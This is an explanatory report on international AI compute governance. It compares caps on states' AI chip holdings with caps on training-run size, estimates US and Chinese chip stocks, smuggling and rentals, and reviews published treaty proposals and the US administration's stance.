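# Limits on AI chip holdings or limits on training runs: how chip-rich and chip-poor states would rank them

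## What is the difference between capping chip holdings and capping training runs?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how much computing hardware each state has, or it could limit how much computation goes into any one AI model. Researchers have drafted such agreements since at least 2023, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, but none is in force. The two limits would burden states in different ways, because the United States has by far the most AI chips, China has a much smaller stock, and most other states have few or none. A state is chip-rich or chip-poor depending on how many AI chips it has relative to others.

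### Chips, training and units

An AI chip is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic behind AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a large body of data and gradually adjusting the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. A developer trains a given model once, perhaps with some later refinement, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

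The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it uses. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

Chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, puts that capacity at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. It also estimates that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP and two years to complete one of 10^24, assuming they use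 8-bit arithmetic and work at half their top speed. That is roughly 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, the rate used in the calculations below.

### The two limits

A holdings cap limits how much AI computing hardware a state, or the firms counted under it, may have. A run cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single model.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, makes nearly the same distinction, between hardware caps, which limit the chips an actor may own and use, and FLOP caps. His FLOP cap limits an actor's total computation over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas a run cap applies to each model separately.

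A state can break a cap on chip holdings while complying with a cap on training runs, or the reverse. Suppose one agreement allowed each state 10,000 H100-equivalents, and another allowed no training run above 10^24 FLOP. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents that uses them all to run existing models has ten times the hardware the first agreement permits, but it complies with the second. A neighbour with 5,000 H100-equivalents is within the holdings cap, but if it uses all of them to train one model, the run passes 10^24 FLOP on the third day and reaches about thirteen times the limit after a month.

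The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. A holdings cap limits only the hardware, so a state can partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A state that used 10,000 H100-equivalents to train one model for a year would reach about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 10^25 to 10^26 that Barnett's figures imply for the leading models of 2025. A run cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs or chips. A state with a million H100-equivalents has enough compute for about 85 runs of just under 10^24 FLOP every day, while a state with a hundred would need almost four months for one. The chip-rich state can therefore run far more experiments under the same cap.

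### Versions of a holdings cap

A holdings cap needs a rule for setting each state's limit, and the rule determines which states bear the burden. A freeze limits every state to the chips it has on a given date. An equal ceiling sets the same limit for every state. A proportional cut requires every state to give up the same percentage of its chips, and a per-capita allowance sets each state's limit in proportion to its population. A production cap instead limits the number of new AI chips made each year and doesn't restrict chips already installed.

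The table applies these rules to three invented states. State A has 900 chips and 300 million people, State B has 90 chips and a billion people, and State C has 10 chips and 700 million people.

| Rule | Most A may have | Most B may have | Most C may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional cut of half | 450 | 45 | 5 |
| Allowance per head, same world total | 150 | 500 | 350 |
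| Production cap, on the first day | 900 | 90 | 10 |

A freeze or a proportional cut leaves A with 90 times as many chips as C, as before. The cut takes 450 chips from A and only five from C, but a diplomat from C could still argue that C gets the worse deal, since it had so few chips to begin with and would lose half of them. An equal ceiling or an allowance per head would take away most of A's chips but only permit C to hold more. C would still have to find a seller and the money for another 90 or 340 chips.

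The production cap initially resembles the freeze, but the two diverge as chips age. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips typically last only a few years. If factories made 100 chips a year for these three states and each chip lasted four years, the total would fall from 1,000 to 400. By then, each state's share would depend entirely on how many of the new chips it had bought. So a production cap without a rule for dividing the chips mostly postpones the argument about how many each state may hold.

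At least two of these rules have precedents in arms control. The SALT I accord of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers, and the START treaty of 1991 limited each country to 6,000 deployed warheads.

Every version that sets a numerical limit for each state also needs a rule for whether a chip counts towards the total of the state where it is located, the state whose firm owns it, or the state whose people use it. A chip in a Gulf data centre that an American firm owns and an Indian company rents could count against the Gulf state, the United States or India. The same cap could be tight or loose for a given state depending on this rule, which might be in an annex.

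### The level of a run cap

A cap on training runs doesn't require a separate limit for each country, and its effect depends almost entirely on how high it is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements and for ways of verifying them. Four propose a threshold above which training would be prohibited, and these thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

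A cap of 10^24 would rule out training runs of a size that developers already carry out. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had made between 50 and 100 models above that size by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. About 120 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 in a hundred days, so the cap would bind fairly small firms, including firms in states not generally considered AI powers. Reaching 10^25 in the same time takes about 1,200 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft estimates that about 30 models were above that line as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.

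To reach a cap of 10^27, a developer would need some 120,000 H100-equivalents for those hundred days. On Barnett's figures, that limit is at least ten times higher than the leading runs of 2025, so it would not have stopped any developer that year. It would later hurt the few states whose firms could otherwise exceed it. "A run cap" can thus mean a rule that hurts dozens of countries now or one that eventually hurts one or two, and a state could reasonably favour one and reject the other.

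### What the published proposals contain

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty based on a run cap. Parties would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, and meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. They would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but could hold as much of it as they liked. The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so on a plain reading a party would also have to switch off existing models above the 10^24 threshold, which is harsher than most run caps. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, also recommends a cap at 10^24 FLOP, with a multinational institution to enforce it.

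Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) puts the training limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and also limits inference. No single AI system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's training compute counts toward the small model's total, which makes the limit harder to evade. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. A state could still own any number of chips and run many permitted systems at once.

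*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes capping chip production as well as stopping large training runs. Training limits would be enforced partly by counters inside the chips that halt a run when it reaches its limit, and the paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. For production, countries or blocs such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement, somewhat as OPEC members coordinate oil output. A state that buys chips but doesn't make them would have no say in this part of the scheme unless the agreement gave it one.

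The export controls in the same proposal are closer to a holdings cap, since regulators could cap how many chips each buyer may purchase. But a cap on purchases would not cover chips a state already has or makes itself. Koopmanschap and Barten find production caps in only two of the eight proposals they review, this one and the MIRI draft, and their lists of policies do not include a limit on a state's total stock.

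The MIRI draft of November 2025 is mainly a cap on training runs, with extensive verification measures. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Models that predate the agreement have a separate rule, because many of them already exceed 10^24 FLOP and anyone can download some of them. People may keep using these older models but may not train them further by more than 10^23 FLOP.

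American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve a mid-sized run in writing, and either may refuse. The two countries are also the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement. Under another version of the article, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the run may go ahead if the agency in charge neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. For a third country that wants to train a mid-sized model, the difference between these procedures could matter as much as the threshold.

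The draft requires any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor. This rule restricts where chips are kept without capping how many a state may hold. A state could have ten million H100-equivalents and comply, provided that all its clusters above that size were in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a hidden cluster of that size would take two years to reach the forbidden threshold. They would have preferred a lower limit in some respects, but smaller clusters are harder to find, and they did not want the rule to catch hobbyists. The rule exists to support the cap on training runs, which inspectors could hardly check without a register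 of where the chips are.

Two other provisions do affect the number of chips. The council may cap how many AI chips are made each year, with room for replacements and modest growth. Parties would also refuse by default to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. The draft's first article goes further and gives only parties the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that imports all its chips and doesn't sign would face something between a freeze on its holdings and a cap of zero.

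A cap on training runs has gaps wherever it is set. Better algorithms weaken it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what once took 27 times as much. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, because newer methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips that large-scale training used to require, as Al Ramiah and colleagues report. And a run cap does not limit inference, so a state may use every chip it owns to run existing models.

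A holdings cap seems to do little better than a cap on training runs at slowing improvements in algorithms, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett examined 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A hardware cap of just eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, and so would a FLOP cap at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The count omits unpublished failed experiments, so the research probably used more computation than the papers show, but researchers under a cap would use computation more sparingly. The MIRI draft would address this by restricting some AI research directly, which neither kind of cap can do.

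### How to infer a ranking

No government appears to have published a ranking of the two caps, and the proposals above come from researchers and advocates. Any ranking therefore has to be inferred from what a state would lose, what it has said, and what it has already put into law or refused.

A state's losses from a cap should be measured against the future it expects without an agreement. Imagine two states with 90 chips each. One expects to have 1,000 in three years, and the other, which faces export controls, expects to have 110. A freeze would leave the first state 910 chips short of what it expected and the second only 20 short. Rivals' losses also matter. A government might accept a painful cap if it thought the cap would hurt a competitor more, or reject a painless one that locked in the competitor's lead. Outsiders cannot observe any of this directly, and governments do not always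 act on the interests that outsiders would assign to them.

Statements help with that, though they are easy to make and rarely mention either cap by name. Usually one can only match a stated principle to a design. For instance, a government that demands equal access to computing power would have trouble defending a freeze at home.

Laws and refusals deserve more weight than speeches because they require a government to give something up. The EU's AI Act contains a FLOP threshold, and so did a 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, which required registration of models above 10^26 FLOP. Both show a government treating training computation as something it can regulate. But a duty to report a run is much weaker than a ban on it, and weaker still than a promise to another state. Many chip-poor states have neither large chip stocks to lose nor AI laws to examine, so inferences about them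 have to rely on speeches and votes and deserve less confidence.

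## Who holds the chips, and what would each cap take from them?

About 72% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers have delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI hardware and models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about European AI policy, puts Europe's share of the world's capacity at roughly 5%.

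The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports from the same data that the United States received 60 to 63% of new capacity in each year from 2022 to 2024, and 72% in 2025. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), reports that it received 78% in the first half of 2026.

China's industry ministry publishes a national total for computing power, but the United States doesn't, because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it by different standards (The Star, *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, 2026). The numbers below are therefore outsiders' estimates, mostly Epoch's, and some could be wrong by a factor of two.

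### Why estimates for China range from 5% to 15%

The lowest estimate counts only what Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The highest estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is based on where clusters are located. In a dataset of large computing clusters, it found 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The figures are for May 2025, before the latest rise in the American share, and cover only the clusters that researchers could find. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public about Chinese data centres.

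China's share of the world's AI chips depends heavily on whether smuggled and rented chips are counted. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies had legally bought or made about 1.2 million of them, or about 6%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, which brings the total to about 1.9 million, or 9%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies rented roughly another million abroad, which brings the total to 2.9 million, or 14%. ChinaTalk assumes less smuggling and more domestic production, and its own total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

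Smuggled chips make up about a third of the estimated total inside China, and Epoch estimated their number in two ways. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Epoch adjusts that number upwards for undetected cases and downwards for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have reached China. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's chips would be smuggled. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected; Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80%.

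Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch's Isabel Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's share also depends on the unit. 何's report puts it at about 18% by number of chips, regardless of speed, because Chinese buyers depend more on slower models. The chips behind the 5% estimate make up about 11.5% of the world total when measured by electricity because, as Europe 2031 points out, Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work.

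| What the estimate counts | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Computing capacity delivered to China or made there | 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% |
| Electricity use of Chinese-owned chips | 2026 | About 11.5% |
| Owned, smuggled and rented capacity together | Early 2026 | About 14% |
| Performance of known large clusters in China | May 2025 | 15% |
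| Number of chips, whatever their speed | 2022 to mid-2026 | About 18% |

A treaty would have to pick one of these units. If it froze the number of chips, a state could still add computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. An Nvidia B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much as an H100, so a state that can buy B200s would gain far more from these replacements.

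Counting H100-equivalents closes the loophole for training but only partly for inference, which depends heavily on a chip's memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. The newest American designs benefit even more from the loophole. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch's model, one GB300 provides eight times the inference capacity of an H200, an older chip about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. In a test on one model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput, so the real advantage may be smaller.

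### Which state does a chip count against?

Epoch AI's customs count assigns each chip to the country where it ends up, while its ownership count assigns it to the company that owns it, even if another company rents it. Epoch AI notes that large American companies often build data centres abroad. It estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock.

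The United States has about 72% by location and at least 71% by ownership, not counting its smaller firms. The two totals are close, but they cover partly different chips. For example, Oracle's data centre in Batam, Indonesia, counts only toward the ownership total. Similarly, Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that some of the five companies' investment, which came to $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, goes to other countries, though a large majority stays in the United States.

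Whether a cap counts chips by location or by use matters much more for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's supply. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch can link to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Counting by location would make Malaysia look chip-rich because of those sites, while counting by use would put the same chips in China's total.

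The table applies three counting rules to the estimates for the end of 2025. It keeps the American total at 14.4 million, or 72% of 20 million, although changing the rule would change that number too.

| Rule | China's total | American chips for each Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | 1.2 million | 12 |
| Location, with smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 7.6 |
| Use, with smuggled and rented chips | 2.9 million | 5 |

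A freeze based on the first line would fix China's stock at a twelfth of the American stock, and a freeze based on the third would fix it at a fifth. Negotiators could therefore agree on a freeze in principle and still disagree widely about the ratio it should lock in.

Each rule also gives states a reason to misreport or rearrange their holdings. Under a freeze, a state gains from a high starting count, so China would have a reason to declare its smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, but the United States would in effect grant an amnesty by accepting the declaration. Under an equal ceiling or a proportional cut, states would have a reason to report fewer chips, and the smuggled ones would be the easiest to hide. If China hid 660,000 chips and declared the other 1.2 million, it would have about 55% more than it admitted.

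Counting chips by location leaves a larger loophole. If every state were allowed 2 million chips, American companies could ship their 12.4 million surplus chips to seven countries that had none and keep using them from the United States. Counting chips by owner would prevent this, but companies often share ownership of data centres with developers and outside investors, sometimes through special-purpose companies, which would leave plenty of room for legal disputes over whose chips they are.

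A rule based on use comes closest to tracking who benefits from the chips, but inspectors would struggle to apply it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. A contract can also change who uses a chip without anyone moving it. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, then cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern. Under a use rule, the lease would have added 100,000 chips to China's total and the cancellation would have removed them. A new American rule on such rentals, also from November, could reduce that total much further if the government enforces it.

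### Holdings caps on a stock of 20 million chips

To compare the caps, we assume a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents ("chips" from here on), split in proportion to the customs shares. The United States then has 14.4 million, China 2.0 million and everyone else 3.6 million.

The total of 20 million is already out of date. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Deliveries suggest a similar number. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 3 million between April and September. Multiplying the chip numbers below by two and a half gives estimates for late 2026. This section uses 20 million because it is easier to follow and the ratios don't depend on the total.

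| Rule | United States | China | All others | American chips for each Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | 3.6 million | 7.2 |
| Equal ceiling at China's level | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | Up to 2.0 million each | 1 |
| Proportional cut of half | 7.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 7.2 |
| Allowance per head | 0.8 million | 3.4 million | 15.8 million | 0.24 |

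A freeze switches off no chips, so its whole cost lies in the chips a state would otherwise have bought.

If every state were capped at China's level, the United States would have to idle 12.4 million chips, or 86% of its stock. Probably no other state would have to idle any, since all of Europe has only about a million. Google alone has 5 million, more than twice what the whole United States would be allowed, so the government would have to decide which companies kept their chips.

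The proportional cut would take 7.2 million chips from the United States and 1.0 million from China. The gap between them would halve, from 12.4 million to 6.2 million, but the ratio would stay at 7.2 to 1. A government worried about its rival's lead would therefore see an improvement only if it measures that lead in number of chips rather than as a ratio.

The effect of a cap also depends on what the remaining chips can do. A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's stock from demand, by adding up the computation required for chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses. It found that China needed at least about 560,000 chips for inference and training in early 2026. On that estimate, a 50% cut would take China's reserves and its room to grow but leave enough chips for its existing services. However, the figure relies on guesses about how intensively Chinese companies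 use their chips, and demand has probably grown since.

The per-head allowance would reverse the present order. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and would keep 0.8 million chips, losing 94% of what it has now. China, with about 17% of the world's people, could add 1.4 million. The rest of the world could hold more than four times as many chips as it does now, if it could get them.

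### Run caps on the same stock

A cap on training runs takes no chips away, so one has to ask what each state could still train. The number of chips a run requires is

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Assume a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, utilisation of 40% and a run of 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. One chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP during the run. These are 16-bit speeds and cautious assumptions. The faster 8-bit rate used earlier for the MIRI draft would cut the number of chips by about 60%.

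| Run cap | Chips for one run in 90 days | Runs the United States could make at once | Runs China could make at once | A state with 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 320 | About 45,000 | About 6,200 | About 120 at once |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 160,000 | About 90 | About 12 | One in a year |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 | About 45 | About 6 | One in two years |

The compute in the middle row is about that of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI believes was for Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI. Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is well above the range that Barnett's figures imply for the leading models of 2025. If the estimate is right, a cap of 10^27 is twice the largest known run. Epoch finds that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it doubles in a little over five months.

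If each state used all its chips to train one model for 90 days with no cap, the United States could in principle reach about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, China about 6 × 10^27 and the state with 40,000 chips about 1.2 × 10^26. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run would give all three the same maximum, though the United States could still make far more runs.

At 10^27, the United States and China again have the same maximum, but the small state reaches only an eighth of the limit in 90 days. It could reach the limit in about two years, but its model would then be competing with others trained on newer chips and with better methods. A state with a few hundred chips would not get near the limit. A low cap therefore nearly equalizes the largest model each state can train, while a high cap equalizes it only among the few states that can reach the cap.

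All these counts assume that a state can pool all its chips for training, which is far from true. Chips used to answer users' questions aren't available for training, and rival companies don't lend each other their clusters. The numbers of simultaneous runs are therefore upper limits for both countries, and the real ratio could be higher or lower than 7.2 to 1.

It may well be higher. The demand-side analysis in ChinaTalk assumes that China uses only about 128,000 chips as a dedicated training cluster. Those chips would need almost four months for a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that one American site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 chips, enough to finish the same run in three weeks. It now ranks another American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the world's largest. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2,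 which suggests that it has about 50,000 chips, perhaps somewhat more, and would need around ten months for the run.

American companies also benefit from concentrating chips at single sites. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. American companies therefore depend less and less on linking distant clusters. China could narrow the gap somewhat by renting large clusters abroad and using new methods to train across several sites.

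### Growth, and the future without an agreement

Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips will be scarce. Even so, a state's current holdings are a poor guide to what it would have in three years.

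China's own production is small by comparison. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are about 25 times as much. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make more chips, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still puts its output at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In both forecasts, Huawei falls further behind because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

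Under these forecasts, a state with few chips could do better with a freeze than with no agreement. In this example, the world's stock grows from the same 20 million chips to 50 million in a year. The United States takes 78% of the 30 million new chips, the same share as in the first half of 2026. China is assumed to take 5%. Huawei's expected output would account for about 3% of the new chips, and imports, smuggling and smaller Chinese makers could supply the rest of China's share.

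| After one year | Freeze | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 37.8 million |
| China | 2.0 million | 3.5 million |
| American chips for each Chinese chip | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Gap | 12.4 million | 34.3 million |

Under the freeze, China forgoes 1.5 million chips and the United States forgoes 23.4 million. If China's government mostly cares about its position relative to the United States, the freeze is clearly better for it. If it mostly wants computing power for its own economy, the freeze is worse, because the 3.5 million chips it would otherwise have can do more work than 2.0 million, however many the United States has. Both motives are plausible, and these figures don't show which is stronger.

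The result also depends on China's 5% share of new chips. With the United States taking 78%, the ratio moves against China unless China takes more than about 11%. Forecasts disagree on whether it will. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's access to AI compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is slower than the world's recent growth, and it includes a rise in rented chips from 1 million to 2.8 million that the American rule of November 2026 could prevent. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031, but it measures share in gigawatts, which overstates China's computing power. Chinese planners who believed this second forecast would have much less reason to sign a freeze.

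A freeze is least attractive to states that have few chips now but expect many. Epoch AI's cluster database lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due around 2030. Epoch very roughly estimates the campus's capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, which equals its estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A freeze that counted chips by location would stop the project, while the effect of one that counted them by owner or user would depend on how much of the campus American companies owned or rented.

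### Ageing chips

Chips wear out or become obsolete, so a freeze needs a rule on replacement. The Institute for Progress notes that earlier generations were used to train leading models for about four years. They can do less demanding work after that, but their full lifetime is disputed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from the world's stock, on the grounds that recent sales make up most of it.

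With a four-year chip life, the stock would shrink slowly at first and then quickly if production stopped, because most of the chips are new. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in each recent year, about 12 million of the 20 million chips at the end of 2025 had been sold during that year, nearly 5 million the year before and 3 million earlier. A complete halt in production would leave about 17 million chips at the end of 2027, 12 million at the end of 2028 and almost none a year later. States might sign the agreement more readily because the first two years would be fairly comfortable, but they might also find it harder to keep once it became very painful.

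As in the earlier example of three invented states, the stock under a production cap settles at annual output multiplied by the life of a chip. If chips last four years, 5 million new ones a year would keep the world's stock at 20 million. But the 2026 rate is more than 23 million a year, and a cap at that level would let the stock grow to over 90 million. A production cap therefore reduces holdings only if it is below the rate at which old chips are retired.

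Chip ageing would probably hurt China sooner than the United States. The American share of deliveries has risen since 2024, so the average American chip is likely to be newer. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia also won't service large clusters of smuggled chips. It is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

China, however, might be able to maintain a frozen stock without American chips. Replacing 2.0 million chips every four years takes 500,000 a year. Epoch's forecast for 2026 includes about 990,000 Huawei chips that could use Chinese memory, much of it a slower type. Each does roughly half the work of an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s. The close match is partly luck, and Huawei's software would make the replacements less useful than their rated speed suggests. China also has little prospect of matching American growth without American chips. Most other states make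 no AI chips, so their frozen allowances would last only as long as someone sold them replacements.

A cap on training runs stays fixed while the world's chip stock grows, so more states can reach it each year. A state with 40,000 chips takes a year to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it could complete one in 90 days after about eighteen months, whereas a freeze on holdings would keep it at 40,000 chips.

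## How would the United States and its firms rank the two caps?

The American government's first choice is no cap. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Nobody in his administration appears to have said which cap would be less bad. Any ranking is therefore an inference from what the country would lose under each cap and from what its government already does about chips.

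### The administration's objections

Officials mostly base their arguments on the AI race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the government's dealings with Beijing on AI, said on 8 September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The remark seemed partly aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported that he also said the United States can't pause because China won't.

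Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which came out four days after the Breitbart event at which Bessent spoke. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) counted this as his third rejection of safety rules in three days. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason as Bessent.

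David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, took a slightly different position. He wrote that companies should slow down if they find their unreleased models frightening, and that they don't need anyone's permission. On that view, a company may limit its own training runs as much as it likes, but no rule should force it to.

Trump sounded more flexible in a CBS interview shortly before the November summit. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which in his view has no guardrails. Taken literally, his objection is to rules that bind only Americans, so a cap that bound China equally would meet that objection. But the interview is weak evidence that he would sign either cap, because he didn't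 say what guardrails he had in mind, and in Shenzhen he rejected international rules too.

The steps the Trump administration has agreed with China don't limit the amount of computing. They include a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models, both of which Bessent described in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has also said that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, although VOA notes that this doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks.

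The administration does want to limit other countries' chips. Bessent told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries is "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Export controls work somewhat like a holdings cap that applies only to the buyer. Some chips get past them, and the government licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but they burden the United States far less than a cap on its own chips would.

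### If Washington had to accept a cap

If a serious accident or pressure from voters made refusal impossible, the likely order would be a run cap first, a freeze second and an equal ceiling third. This assumes a run cap near or above the size of today's largest runs.

A run cap of that kind would affect only a small share of American chips. On the assumptions used earlier, the largest known training run would occupy about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 1% of the 14.4 million in the American stock. Firms could still use the other 99% to answer users' questions, select advertisements, test ideas and train smaller models. The owners would keep their hardware and most of the income from it.

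Under a cap on training runs, the United States would give up the chance to train models that no rival can match. In principle, it could pool enough chips for a run about seven times the size of China's largest, and the cap would eliminate that advantage. It would still have about seven times as many chips as China for everything else.

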